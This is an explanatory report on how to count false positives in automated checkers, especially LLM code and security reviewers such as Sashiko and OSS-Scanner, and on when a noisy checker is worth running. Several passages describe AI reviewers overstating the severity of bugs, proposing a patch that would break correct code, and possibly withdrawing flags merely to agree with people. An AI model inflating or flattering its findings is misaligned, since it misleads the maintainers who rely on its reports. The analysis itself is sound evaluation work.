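# False positives in automated LLM checks, and when an imperfect checker is worth using

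## How a checker's errors are counted

An automated checker is a script, a language model or a combination of the two that examines items one at a time and either flags each as defective or passes it. The items can be almost anything, such as code changes, exam answers, bibliography entries, scientific papers or logs of an AI agent's actions. A false positive, or false alarm, occurs when the checker flags a sound item, and a false negative, or miss, occurs when it passes a defective one. In most collections, sound items far outnumber defective ones, so a checker that wrongly flags only a small share of the sound items can still raise more false alarms than correct ones. Whether it is still worth running depends on whether the benefits of its flags outweigh the work and harm they cause. Judging this requires counting the errors properly, and published figures often count them in incompatible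 ways.

### Kinds of checker

The oldest kind of checker is a fixed set of rules. A static analyser, for example, searches source code for patterns that often accompany bugs, without running the program. A simpler script might only check whether a citation's DOI, its permanent identifier, exists. A language model can also write the rules. KNighter, one of the tools compared in *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026), uses one to write bug checkers, which then run as ordinary programs.

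The next kind of checker is a language model that reads each item alongside a rubric (a written description of what counts as a defect) and returns a verdict. It works only from the text it is given and what it learned in training, so it can guess whether a program crashes but cannot run it to find out. A model agent can run the code, open other files or query a database before it decides. The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) distinguishes judges that carry out such checks from judges that score a fixed context. Some products use several agents at once. In Anthropic's *Code Review*, which comments on proposed code changes, each agent looks for a different class of bug, and a verification step then tests the candidate bugs against the code's actual behaviour to filter out false positives.

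Some checkers act as gates, which automatically block the items they flag. GitHub, for example, lets administrators set quality thresholds, and a code change that falls below them cannot merge. Advisory checkers only show their flags to a person. Anthropic's Code Review is advisory by default, since its check always ends in a "neutral" result that never blocks a merge, but Anthropic also explains how a team can block merges based on the number of serious findings in the output. Doing this doesn't change the error rates, but a false positive that a developer previously only had to read now blocks the change.

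### The two-by-two table

Take 1,000 items, of which 50 are defective. The checker flags 80% of the defective items and 10% of the sound ones. Every item then falls into one of four cells:

| | Defective | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 true flags | 95 false flags | 135 |
| Passed | 10 misses | 855 correct passes | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all items that are defective before any check, here 50 of 1,000, or 5%. Three of the other measures each use the counts from a single column. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of defective items that the checker flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of sound items that it passes, here 855 of 950, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of sound items that it flags, here 95 of 950, or 10%, and equals one minus specificity.

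Precision is the share of flags that are right. In the table's top row, 40 of 135 flags are right, so precision is about 30%. A person who works through this checker's flags will find that about seven in ten are wrong, even though the checker correctly passes nine in ten sound items.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is a poor measure of a checker when defects are rare. This checker gets 895 of 1,000 items right, but a script that passed every item without reading it would get 950 right.

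The meaning of sensitivity and specificity also depends on which outcome a source treats as "positive". *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies models that grade answers, and treats "correct" as the positive verdict. Its sensitivity is therefore the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, which is specificity in the table above. The judge in its worked example has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. In this report's terms, that judge catches 70% of defects and has a false positive rate of 10%.

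### Precision depends on the base rate

Call the base rate *b*, the sensitivity *s* and the false positive rate *f*. Defective items make up a share *b* of the collection and the checker flags a share *s* of them, so true flags amount to *b* × *s* of all items. Sound items make up 1 − *b*, and the checker flags a share *f* of those, so false flags amount to (1 − *b*) × *f*. Precision is the true flags divided by all the flags:

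precision = *b s* / (*b s* + (1 − *b*) *f*)

In the running example, the probability of a defect given a flag is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.095), or 0.296 (about 30%). This formula is Bayes' rule, which here converts the probability of a flag given a defect (80%) into the probability of a defect given a flag.

The rule is easier to use with odds. Before the check, the odds that an item is defective are 50 to 950, or 1 to 19. A flag multiplies those odds by *s*/*f*, which here is 8, and gives 8 to 19. The factor of 8 belongs to the checker. The starting odds belong to whatever someone has pointed it at, and they can swamp the checker's contribution:

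| Base rate | Defective items per 1,000 | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5 | 4 | 99.5 | 4% |
| 5% | 50 | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 20% | 200 | 160 | 80 | 67% |

A team that tried this checker on a troubled codebase would call it good, but a team with a mature codebase would probably turn it off within a week.

In *Prevalence Determines Precision*, Huang, Wan and Ou (2026) measured the effect on real data. Their detector looks for sudden jumps in the price of S&P 500 futures and treats each jump as the moment of an economic announcement. Official calendars show which announcements really happened. The detector's precision was 100% on Federal Reserve meeting days, where every candidate was real; 91% on first Fridays of the month, where 82% were real; and 18% on business days 6 to 16 of each month, where 10.5% were real. Averaging the first two results would have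 given a prediction of 95.5% for the third set, while Bayes' rule gives 17.7%. The Federal Reserve dates could not have revealed the drop in precision, because false positives are impossible when every candidate is real.

Sensitivity and the false positive rate carry over to new material better than precision does, though not perfectly. Huang and colleagues had to use each set's own sensitivity to get so close, and sensitivity ranged from 90% on the Federal Reserve's days to about two-thirds on the third set. The false positive rate can also change. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested checkers for fabricated citations and found that most language models flag too many genuine papers that appeared after their training data ended.

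The same benchmark shows how much a test set can overstate a checker's precision. A little over half of its entries are fabricated. GPT-5.1, by now an old model, caught 83.7% of those and flagged 41.1% of the valid ones, for a precision of about 71%. If only 2% of citations were fabricated, the same two rates would give a precision of 4%, or 24 false alarms for every fabricated citation found. The share in real bibliographies may well be lower still. Kim and colleagues recount that the company GPTZero found fabricated citations in 53 of the 4,841 papers accepted at the NeurIPS 2025 conference, and each paper cites dozens of works.

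### Two quantities called "false positive rate"

"A 20% false positive rate" can mean either that the checker flags 20% of sound items or that 20% of its flags are wrong. Statisticians usually call the second quantity the false discovery rate, and it equals one minus precision. If 50 of 1,000 items are defective and the checker catches 80% of them, it raises 40 true flags, along with 190 false ones under the first meaning or 10 under the second. A team that confuses the two meanings could expect 50 flags and receive 230.

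Both usages are established. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, notes that Stefan Axelsson's 2000 paper on intrusion detection, which brought the base-rate problem to computer security, equates "false alarm rate" with the share of sound items flagged. The glossary in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multiple Testing Error Rates* (2013) lists "False Alarm Rate" and "False Positives Rate" as names for the false discovery rate. Programmers often mean the false discovery rate too. For example, *Deploying Static Analysis* (2022) puts false positives at "very roughly, 20%" while discussing the reports that a developer has to dismiss.

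Semgrep's *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025) uses names for its error rates that could easily mislead. The security company ran two coding agents on 11 open-source web applications, and its researchers examined every finding by hand. Of Claude Code's 330 findings, 46 were real vulnerabilities, which Semgrep reported as a 14% true positive rate and an 86% false positive rate. In the terms of the table, 14% is the precision, and 86% is the share of findings that were wrong. These figures don't show that the agent misses six bugs in seven, as they would if 14% were its sensitivity, or that it flags 86% of sound code. Semgrep acknowledged that it could not accurately measure misses on real applications. Sensitivity and the false positive rate have different denominators, so they need not add up to 100%. If two published rates always do, they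 are probably both shares of the flags.

Some reports give an error rate without its denominator. The documentation of the Linux Foundation's *Sashiko*, a system of agents that reviews changes to the Linux kernel, reports that it found 53.6% of the bugs in a test built from 1,000 recent bug-fixing commits. This sensitivity is respectable, since human reviewers had missed all of those bugs. The documentation also describes false positives as "well within 20% range", based on limited manual review, but doesn't state what the 20% is a share of. Measuring the false positive rate requires items known to be sound, which a collection of known bugs doesn't provide. In *Re: Introduce Sashiko*, a mailing-list exchange about the tool he helped to build, Gushchin (2026) asked for a vetted set of "officially perfect commits", but the kernel maintainer Lorenzo Stoakes doubted that any exist.

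The hit rate can also depend on whether reviews or comments are counted. *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026) recounts a later dispute over Sashiko in which the maintainer Andrew Morton cited a hit rate of about 60% on actual bugs. Stoakes objected that this figure counted reviews, and that one review can contain many comments. Suppose ten reviews contain five comments each, and six of the reviews have one correct comment while the other four have none. The hit rate is then 60% per review but 12% per comment, and the reader has to deal with the individual comments.

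### Why catching every defect proves nothing

A script that flags all 1,000 items catches all 50 defects. Its sensitivity is 100%, but its false positive rate is also 100%, and its precision is 5%, the same as the base rate. Anyone checking its flags still has to read the whole collection. A script that flags items at random also has a precision of about 5%. A flag is evidence of a defect only when precision is above the base rate, which happens exactly when sensitivity is above the false positive rate.

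Some serious systems fail this test. The multi-agent detector in *Recall Without Discrimination* (2026) flagged 82.7% of vulnerable code samples and 85.0% of safe ones. With its retrieval of known vulnerability patterns turned off, sensitivity rose to 92.0% and the false positive rate to 94.1%. The paper defends this trade by arguing that a miss may lead to a breach, while a false positive takes only an engineer's time. That argument applies equally to the one-line script, which avoids the detector's cost of 46 cents per sample.

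A precision figure needs the same comparison. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) tested static analysers on working applications written by the model DeepSeek-V4.1-flash. Of the flagged applications, 38.6% were exploitable, compared with 41.0% of all the working applications, so a developer picking applications at random would have done slightly better. The checker in the running example has a lower precision, 30%, but its flags raise the odds of a defect eightfold.

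The question became public in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Stanislav Fort, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, replied that eight out of eight small, cheap models also found the announcement's flagship bug, in the FreeBSD operating system, once they were shown the relevant function. A reader then gave one of those models the repaired function, and it still reported a vulnerability. Fort then ran six models three times each on both versions. They flagged the broken code in all 18 runs and the repaired code in 12 of 18. Three of the models flagged both versions every time, so their verdicts gave no information about whether this function was broken. Because the test covered only one function and the prompt may have nudged the models towards finding something, two-thirds is not an estimate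 of their general false positive rate. *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay on the security writer Bruce Schneier's website, pointed out that Anthropic had published how often contractors agreed with Mythos's severity ratings, but not how often its unfiltered output flagged sound code.

High precision alone proves just as little, since a checker can achieve it by flagging only the one item it is surest of and missing the other 49. In Semgrep's *3.5x more true positives*, a 2026 benchmark, the model Opus 4.8 with a guided prompt had a precision of 71.4% but found only 12.6% of the vulnerabilities. Semgrep's own product, built on the same model, had a precision of 69.4% and found 43.5%.

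## What counts as a false positive

To fill in the two-by-two table, someone has to sort the 1,000 items into defective and sound ones, which requires a definition of a defect. Changing that definition can change every rate, even if the checker's flags stay the same. Suppose the 50 defective items in the running example are code changes with security holes, and the team decides to count ordinary bugs as well. It finds 60 more changes with ordinary bugs, 45 of which the checker had flagged. Of the same 135 flags, 85 are now correct instead of 40, so precision rises from 30% to 63%. The false positive rate falls from 10% to about 6%. Sensitivity drops slightly, from 80% to 77%, because 15 unflagged changes that had counted as sound are now misses.

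### Four reasons to reject a flag

A person may reject a flag because the claim is untrue, or because it is true but describes nothing that needs repair. The claim may also describe a real defect but overstate its seriousness, for example by calling an ordinary bug a security hole. Or the claim may be accurate, but nobody will ever fix the defect. Published figures differ in which of these they count as false positives.

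*Evaluating Static Analysis Defect Warnings On Production Software* (2007) shows how much the definition of a false positive matters. Ayewah, Pugh and colleagues sorted 379 warnings that FindBugs, a static analyser for Java, had raised on Sun's Java Development Kit. Only five came from faulty analysis. Another 160 were about situations that could not arise or would do little harm. In one harmless case, the programmer had deliberately converted an object to the wrong type to force an exception, and had explained this in a comment. FindBugs was right that the conversion would fail, but there was nothing to fix. Of the remaining warnings, 176 seemed to affect what the program does and another 38 seemed to affect it seriously.

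FindBugs had a precision of 99% if only warnings based on faulty analysis count as false positives, 56% if a defect has to affect the program's behaviour, and 10% if the effect has to be serious. Ayewah and colleagues acknowledge that other reviewers would have classified the warnings slightly differently. They also mention an earlier study that counted a warning as false unless the developer believed it could cause significant misbehaviour. The study didn't make this definition clear, so Ayewah and colleagues had to confirm it privately.

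A large share of true flags can be defects that nobody fixes. In May 2009, hundreds of Google engineers spent a "Fixit" week reviewing FindBugs warnings. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (2018) reports that they reviewed 3,954 warnings and filed bug reports for 44% of them, but only 16% were ever fixed. Gushchin described the same problem with the kernel reviewer Sashiko, writing that many of the issues it flags are real, but whether they are worth anyone's time depends on the reader's perfectionism, workload and plans for the code. Stoakes replied that this was far less subjective than Gushchin claimed, and that he couldn't call review subjective while asking for objective feedback. Gushchin suggested that each part of the kernel write down its expectations, which would at least provide a standard for judging the issues.

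### The two curl reports

The curl project, which makes software for transferring data over the internet, has a written standard for what counts as a vulnerability. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, a flaw that is very hard to exploit can still be a low-severity vulnerability. Small memory leaks usually don't qualify, and neither do most crashes that a malicious server can cause, or faults that appear only when an application uses curl's programming interface in undocumented ways. The maintainers still fix the bugs among these, but don't announce them as vulnerabilities.

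In May 2026, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, received a report that someone with access to Claude Mythos Preview had generated. It listed five security vulnerabilities as "confirmed", which meant only that the model had checked its own findings against the source code. After several hours' work, the maintainers accepted one of the five, at low severity. They called another an ordinary bug and the other three false positives, because they pointed to shortcomings that curl's documentation already described. Those three findings may well have described the code's behaviour correctly, but the behaviour wasn't a defect by curl's standard.

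That gives a precision of 20% if only vulnerabilities count as correct findings, and 40% if any real problem counts. The report also listed about twenty ordinary bugs, and Stenberg found barely any false positives among those. If all twenty were right, 22 of the 25 findings, or 88%, were real problems. The model was much better at finding bugs than at judging which ones were vulnerabilities.

Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* describes the same thing happening on a larger scale in November. OSS-Scanner is an Anthropic service that scans open-source projects for security flaws. Its first email to curl reported 45 vulnerabilities, one of medium severity and 44 of low severity. The maintainers accepted five as vulnerabilities, including the medium one, which they downgraded to low. They judged 36 to be ordinary bugs and three not to be bugs at all. The suggested fix for the remaining finding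 would have introduced the reported flaw into correct code.

| What a finding must be to count as right | Findings | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| A vulnerability of the stated severity | 4 of 45 | 9% |
| A vulnerability of any severity | 5 of 45 | 11% |
| A problem that curl had dealt with when Stenberg wrote | 30 of 45 | 67% |
| A real problem of any kind | 41 of 45 | 91% |

The choice of definition can reverse a comparison between checkers. In spring 2026, curl was confirming about 15% to 16% of the vulnerability reports it received, and Stenberg says about 43% of reports in the year before November turned out to be ordinary bugs. So, very roughly, six in ten reports pointed to a real problem. OSS-Scanner did worse than the average reporter at finding vulnerabilities, but much better at finding real problems.

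Even the 11% isn't quite comparable with the earlier figure, because curl's maintainers now reject more of the unlikely scenarios that they would once have accepted as low-severity vulnerabilities. In the spring, they might have accepted some of the 36 ordinary bugs as vulnerabilities, though Stenberg doesn't estimate how many. He concluded that the reports were of high quality but "way too eager" to call their findings vulnerabilities.

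The bar for calling a bug a vulnerability is high partly because each confirmed vulnerability receives an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of security flaws, and security teams around the world then have to check and update their copies of curl. Stenberg considers that too much work for bugs that nobody is likely to exploit. It makes sense for a project to have a low threshold for fixing a bug and a much higher one for publishing an alert about it, so a checker can have few false positives by the first standard and many by the second.

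Reporters don't always accept the maintainers' verdict. In *Scrutinize our assessments*, Stenberg invites outsiders to object and says the maintainers will reconsider if the argument is convincing. One reporter took a case to MITRE, which arbitrates disputes over CVE entries. The bug made curl accept certain security certificates for host names that begin with a dot, which the internet's naming system doesn't allow. The maintainers had fixed the bug but thought an attack was too unlikely for it to count as a vulnerability. MITRE agreed with them in June 2026, more than four months after the dispute began.

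A written definition can also help the checker. In *Not a Security Issue*, Nesbitt describes running AI-assisted scanners on curl shortly after the May report and finding that they had read the project's policy and applied it themselves. One scanner crashed curl with a 150,000-line configuration file, then filed the crash as an ordinary bug because the attack required a user to run curl with the attacker's settings. Nesbitt had the impression that the scanners produced less noise on curl than on projects without a written policy. A policy doesn't always prevent false positives, however, since curl had one when OSS-Scanner reported those 36 ordinary bugs as vulnerabilities.

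### Google's "effective" false positives

*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* defines an effective false positive as any report after which the developer takes no positive action, whether or not the report was correct. It gives the example of a check that flags code for searching a table's values when the programmer probably meant to search its keys. If the programmer did mean to search the values, the flag is wrong, but it isn't an effective false positive if the programmer rewrites the line anyway to make it clearer. A correct report is an effective false positive if the programmer ignores it because they don't understand it.

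A big advantage of this definition is that nobody has to establish whether each flag is correct. Google's code review tool has "Please fix" and "Not useful" buttons. If an analyser's "Not useful" clicks exceed 10% of its "Please fix" clicks, the team in charge disables it until its author improves it. In early 2018, developers clicked "Not useful" about 250 times a day and "Please fix" more than 5,000 times. The clicks don't match the definition exactly, because a developer who silently ignores a report clicks neither button. Amazon's engineers use a similar measure, the share of recommendations that lead to a code change. *Long term static analysis rule quality monitoring using true negatives* explains that they can't calculate precision and recall on industrial code because nobody knows the correct answers.

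The measure also includes confusing messages, which a count of untrue claims would leave out even though they can waste as much time as wrong ones. The drawback is that the resulting rate depends on who reads the reports and when, as well as on the checker. At Google, Ayewah and colleagues found that the FindBugs warnings developers had fixed were five months old on average, while those still open were nine months old. They suggest that people are less willing to change older code, partly because it has worked so far and partly because its author may have moved on. An overworked team looking after old code will therefore record more effective false positives than a team with time to spare, even if the flags they receive are equally accurate.

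More seriously, a developer may act on a flag that is wrong. If a curl maintainer had trusted the backwards finding and applied its patch, Google's measure would have counted the finding as a success. *False positive identification rate* (iabervon, 2026), a comment on the Linux news site LWN, raised the same worry about Sashiko. A convincing false positive could lead a developer to add a bug, whereas people usually assume that a developer who receives a wrong comment will do nothing and lose only time. Counting effective false positives is therefore reasonable for checks of readability or style, where an unnecessary change does little harm. For security findings, somebody still has to find out whether the claims are true.

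### When the code stays the same

In *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?*, Brian Exelbierd, who works on Linux at Microsoft, wanted to know whether Sashiko raised more false positives than human reviewers do. He began by counting every substantial comment that led to no code change, but soon saw that such comments are not necessarily false positives. A comment can prompt a change in a later patch, or leave everyone more confident that the current one is right.

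Exelbierd then tried calling such comments a burden, but that label didn't fit either. When two people discuss a patch and decide to leave it alone, neither is likely to think the conversation was wasted. They may understand the code better, or explain it better next time so the question doesn't come up again. Exelbierd doesn't count a conversation as a false positive if it changes the people in it.

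This assumption fails when the reviewer is a model. The developer still has to do the work of refuting the flag, but the model doesn't learn from the answer. If it withdraws the flag, nobody can tell whether it did so because of the argument or because it tends to agree with people. And if the maintainer insists on a reply to every comment, the developer has to publicly defend correct code against a machine. Exelbierd suggests letting trusted contributors dismiss flags on instinct. He would also keep a record of what they dismiss so they could find their own blind spots, but he worries that others would use the record against them.

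Commenters on LWN had the same disagreement that week. pm215 (2026) argued in *Everyone insane or what?* that answering a human reviewer's mistaken question passes on knowledge, whereas a false positive from a tool is "pure loss". pbonzini replied that a wrong flag can show where the code needs a comment. Sashiko had pointed pbonzini to six things worth changing in a recent set of patches, including places where better comments would help human readers. calvinowens (2026) reported in *Neat* often learning something from refuting false positives, but could see why a developer in a hurry would feel differently.

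Another commenter, khim, proposed calling a flag false only if it is obvious why the code is fine. The false positive rate would then fall almost to zero, since most of the passages that a language model wrongly flags are tricky enough to deserve a comment. The proposal has some merit, but it doesn't count the mistaken flags that take longest to refute. As pm215 pointed out, the reader still has to work out what the tool is suggesting, establish that it is wrong and dismiss it. A fairer rule would treat an unclear passage as a minor defect in its own right, and credit the checker only if the developer thinks the passage is worth clarifying.

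### Comments, reviews and older bugs

The rate also depends on whether reviews or comments are counted, as the dispute over Sashiko showed. Morton searched his email and found 22 reviews after which the patch's author agreed that something needed changing. In two other cases the author saw no need for changes, one reply was unclear, and some 10 to 15 reviews had no reply yet. Among the clear replies, the hit rate is 22 of 24, or 92%. Stoakes also counted the unclear reply and ten unanswered reviews, and got 22 of 35 reviews, or 63%, with at least one valid comment. From his own experience, he estimated that only about half of the individual comments were valid.

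Longer reviews make this gap wider. Suppose that each comment is right with probability *p*, independently of the others. A review with *n* comments then contains at least one right comment with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If half of all comments are right, independently of each other, then 75% of reviews with two comments and 97% of reviews with five contain at least one right comment. Even a checker whose comments are right only one time in five reaches 67% with five comments per review. A checker can therefore raise its score per review just by commenting more. The effect is smaller but still present if the comments on a patch tend to be right or wrong together. The rate per review is still useful to someone deciding whether a patch should wait for changes.

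Whether a finding counts as a false positive also depends on whether the check is meant to review the patch or the code around it. In *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?*, Exelbierd used scripts to sort 466 findings by their wording, and about 9% concerned bugs that predated the patch. If the question is whether the patch is defective, these findings are false positives even when the bugs are real. They were absent from 81% of the reviews but made up more than a quarter of the text, on average, in the other 19%. Such findings can still be valuable. In May 2026 the developer Kiryl Shutsemau sent in fixes for six older bugs that Sashiko had flagged while reviewing a new feature.

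### Mistakes in the reference labels

Even with an agreed definition and unit, the person who decides which flags are right can be wrong. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* describes a check, introduced at Google in 2014, that flags code passing too many arguments to a certain text-formatting function. About once a week, a developer complained that the check was mistaken, because the number of arguments matched the number of placeholders in the text. The check was right every time, because the function recognised only one type of placeholder and the developers had used others. The complaints stopped after the team rewrote the check's message to explain this. Anyone who had used the complaints as reference labels would have recorded those correct flags as false positives.

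When defects are rare, even a few wrong labels can distort the results badly. Suppose that a person labels all 1,000 items in the running example and mislabels 5% of the defective items and 5% of the sound ones at random. On average, 47.5 of the 50 defective items are correctly labelled defective, but so are 47.5 of the 950 sound items by mistake. Half of the supposed defects are therefore sound, and even a perfect checker would appear to miss half of all defects. Measured against these labels, the running example's checker appears to have a sensitivity of 45% instead of 80%, while its precision barely changes, from 30% to 32%.

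Labels can also err in the other direction, when an item everyone believes is sound contains an undiscovered defect. If a checker finds that defect, its report counts as a false positive. The vetted set of perfect commits that Gushchin asked for would have this problem, because a later fix is good evidence that code was defective, but no comparable event shows that code is sound.

Labelling mistakes are harder to detect when they aren't random. A labeller who reads the checker's explanation before deciding may be persuaded by a well-written false alarm. If that happened with a fifth of the 95 false flags in the running example, 59 of the 135 flags would appear to be true, and the checker's precision would look like 44% instead of 30%. Labellers can avoid this by examining the item before they read the checker's explanation.

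## When a noisy check is better than no check

About seven in ten of the running example's 135 flags are wrong. Whether the flags are still worth reading depends on how much a caught defect is worth, how long a flag takes to read, and how much damage follows when someone believes a false one. A bank could be right to read them and the owner of a weekend project right to ignore them, because a caught defect is worth far more to the bank.

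### From error rates to value

Call the worth of catching a defect *V* and the cost of reading one flag *r*. A false flag may also do damage beyond the reading time, for example when a developer "repairs" correct code. Call the average of that damage over all false flags *d*. A checker that raises *T* true flags and *F* false ones is then worth

value = *T V* − (*T* + *F*) *r* − *F d*

less whatever it costs to run. *V* should include only what the catch actually saves. If the test suite would have caught the same bug an hour later, the flag saved an hour, however serious the bug was.

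OpenAI has published the same calculation for a single flag. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a code reviewer that they trained for Codex, the company's coding agent. They want findings that maximise

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human verification − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

A finding is worth showing if this comes out above zero. With *p* for the probability that the flag is right, the expression becomes *p V* − *r* − (1 − *p*) *d*, which equals zero at

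break-even precision = (*r* + *d*) / (*V* + *d*)

If false flags only waste time, *d* is zero and the break-even precision is *r*/*V*. A team that considers a caught defect worth 20 times the effort of reading a flag breaks even when one flag in 20 is right.

A flag can be right and still not be worth showing. When *p* is 1, its value is *V* − *r*, which is negative if the repair is worth less than the time it takes to read the flag. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of a typo in a comment in a personal research notebook.

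Their rule also applies to individual flags, whereas precision is an average that can hide flags that aren't worth reading. Suppose that 35 of the running example's 135 flags are the same type of complaint, and only one of the 35 is right. If a caught defect is worth 100 and reading a flag takes effort worth 5, the team spends effort worth 175 on those 35 flags to catch one defect worth 100. The team should switch off that type of complaint, even though the checker as a whole is well worth running.

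Choosing the numbers is the hard part. Trębacz and colleagues call their own balance between precision and recall "an opinionated guess" and let users change it through written instructions. When *d* is zero, though, break-even depends only on the ratio of *V* to *r*, so a team only has to decide how many flags it would read to find one bug, without assigning the bug a monetary value.

### The running example

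Suppose catching a defect adds 100 points of value, and reading either a flag or an unflagged item subtracts 5. Suppose also that a person who reads a defective item always recognises the defect and, for now, that false flags do no further harm.

| Strategy | Items read | Defects caught | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Read 135 items at random | 135 | about 7 | 0 |
| Read the checker's 135 flags | 135 | 40 | 3,325 |
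| Read everything | 1,000 | 50 | 0 |

The checker's 40 true flags are worth 4,000 and reading all 135 flags costs 675, for a net gain of 3,325. Reading everything finds ten more defects but costs 5,000, which is what all 50 defects are worth, so the net gain is zero. Reading items at random also breaks even on average, because the base rate happens to equal the break-even precision of 5%, whereas the checker's precision is about six times that.

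Since precision falls with the base rate, there is also a break-even base rate. The checker stops paying when its true flags, each worth *V* − *r* after reading, no longer cover its false ones. With sensitivity *s* and false positive rate *f*, that happens when

*b* / (1 − *b*) = *f* (*r* + *d*) / (*s* (*V* − *r*))

With *d* at zero, the right-hand side is 0.5/76, which gives a base rate of about 0.65%, or one defective item in 153. At that rate, the checker raises about 5 true flags and 99 false ones per 1,000 items, and the value of the defects caught only just offsets the effort of reading all the flags. A team whose code steadily improves may therefore have to retire a checker that was once worth using, even though the checker's error rates haven't changed.

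Now suppose that a tenth of the false flags lead someone to make a harmful change, and that each such change costs 100. On average, there are 9.5 harmful changes, which cost 950 and reduce the checker's value to 2,375. The checker is still well worth using, but its margin for error is much smaller. The harmful changes add an average cost of 10 per false flag, which raises the break-even precision from 5% to 15/110, or about 14%. The break-even base rate roughly triples, to 1.9%.

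### The argument that a noisy checker can't hurt

People who want to switch on every available checker often argue that users can act on the flags if they are useful and ignore them if not, so nobody ends up worse off than before.

A well-known theorem supports this. L. J. Savage and I. J. Good each showed that free information never has negative expected utility for a decision maker who updates by conditionalisation, which in practice means applying Bayes' rule to whatever they learn (summarised in Graves, 2022, *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*). In the running example, every item has a 5% chance of being defective before the check, so reading one is worth 5 − 5 = 0. After the check, a flagged item has a 29.6% chance, so reading it is worth 24.6. A passed item has a 1.2% chance (10 in 865), so reading it would lose 3.8. The reader therefore reads only the flagged items.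 If the flags had carried no information, both groups would have stayed at 5%, and the reader would have made the same choice as without the check. Choosing after seeing the flag can't be worse on average than choosing beforehand, because the earlier choice is still available.

The philosopher Wheeler says the traditional reply to apparent counterexamples is that learning has a hidden drawback in each case. This describes what goes wrong with checkers fairly well. The argument for using a noisy check makes four assumptions, each of which can fail: ignoring a flag takes no time or effort, readers recognise the false flags, the flags don't take attention from better checks, and nobody becomes less careful because a check exists.

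False flags take up a developer's time even if they are ignored. Anyone who wants the 40 true flags has to read the 95 false ones to find them, and has already spent that time when they decide to ignore a false flag. A developer who mutes the checker avoids this work but gets none of the checker's benefits. The argument that ignoring false flags takes no effort is persuasive partly because "ignore" can mean either muting the checker or dismissing a flag after reading it.

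In the LWN discussion of Sashiko, pbonzini argued that more false positives are acceptable from a tool that interprets variable names and looks up related code than from Coverity, an older static analyser. pm215 replied that dismissing a false flag takes the same work whatever the tool. That seems right about *r*, but pbonzini's conclusion could still hold if the newer tool finds more valuable bugs, since a higher *V* lowers the break-even precision.

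A project can also stop letting people ignore a checker's flags. LWN's *The role of LLMs in patch review* reports that Andrew Morton, who maintains the kernel's memory-management code, proposed requiring patch authors to respond to Sashiko's feedback. According to *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?*, Lorenzo Stoakes and others objected that the tool was too noisy and added to the burden on already overworked maintainers. Under Morton's rule, patch authors must reply to each false flag as well as read it, so the break-even precision rises. The rule could still be right, since it may also stop authors from skipping true flags, but its supporters can no longer say that false flags are harmless because people can ignore them.

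A gate acts on every flag before anyone has read it. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) covers this situation in theory. It studies decision makers who hold a range of probabilities instead of a single one, and proves that cost-free information can have negative value for them if they must act on it. Under the same decision rule, the value can't be negative if they may ignore the information.

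The number of readers matters too. If ten people read each of the 135 flags, the reading costs 6,750 and the checker produces a net loss of 2,750. In *Re: Stop false review statements*, Theodore Tso (2026) says the developers of ext4, a Linux file system, first sent Sashiko's reviews only to the patch's author and the maintainer. They decided to copy the reviews to the whole mailing list once people were satisfied that the false positive rate was low enough. With a trial like this, fewer people read the flags while a project finds out how good they are. Tso adds that the developers of each part of the kernel are deciding for themselves, which makes sense if their bugs and spare time differ.

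**Readers recognise false flags.** Good's proof assumes that the decision maker will respond correctly to what they learn. Neth argues in *Rational Aversion to Information* that people often have good reason to doubt this about themselves, and that those who do can be rationally required to turn down free and relevant information. A developer who knows that confident bug reports easily sway them is in this position.

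The commenter iabervon warned that if Sashiko catches half the bugs in the code it reviews but leads developers to add twice as many, the code gets worse. Another commenter, Paf, thought the worry overblown. In Paf's experience, the tool's firm requests for a fix were rarely wrong, and its weaker comments were usually worded tentatively. That would help a great deal, since readers can treat tentative comments with suspicion, but it is one user's impression. Sashiko correctly identified a bug the first time calvinowens encountered it, but calvinowens also recalls being confused by the solutions it proposed. So even a correct flag can come with bad advice, as a false one did when OSS-Scanner sent curl a patch that would have broken correct code.

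Readers also make the opposite mistake of dismissing true flags. The formula counts all 40 true flags as catches, but if readers dismiss half of them, the catches are worth 2,000 and the total drops to 1,325.

**The flags don't take attention from better checks.** Reading the 135 flags takes 675 units of time. Suppose a senior engineer could have spent that time on the parts of the code that had caused trouble before, and found 45 defects there. The checker found 40, so using it means finding five fewer defects, even though the value formula still gives 3,325. For a busy reader, *r* should therefore be the value of what they would otherwise have done, which may be much higher than their hourly wage.

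A noisy checker can also make people ignore a good one. pm215 recalls advice from Coverity's creators that having more than 30% of reports wrong is "definitely bad", because users stop paying attention and miss the real problems too. The running example's checker is wrong 70% of the time, so on that advice nobody should ship it, although its calculated value is 3,325. That calculation assumes people keep reading the reports. If they stop, the checker is worth nothing, which is no worse than not having it. But if it posts to the same inbox as a more reliable checker and people stop opening the inbox, they miss the reliable checker's reports too.

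**A noisy check is better than none if people don't relax because it exists.** Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance "a serious risk", since teams may come to treat a clean review as a guarantee. Some relaxation is reasonable. In the running example, a pass lowers the chance of a defect from 5% to 1.2%, and at that level reading the item is no longer worthwhile. But this is true only of the defects the checker looks for, and only if its sensitivity is 80%. A pass from a security checker, for example, gives a reviewer no reason to look less carefully for design mistakes.

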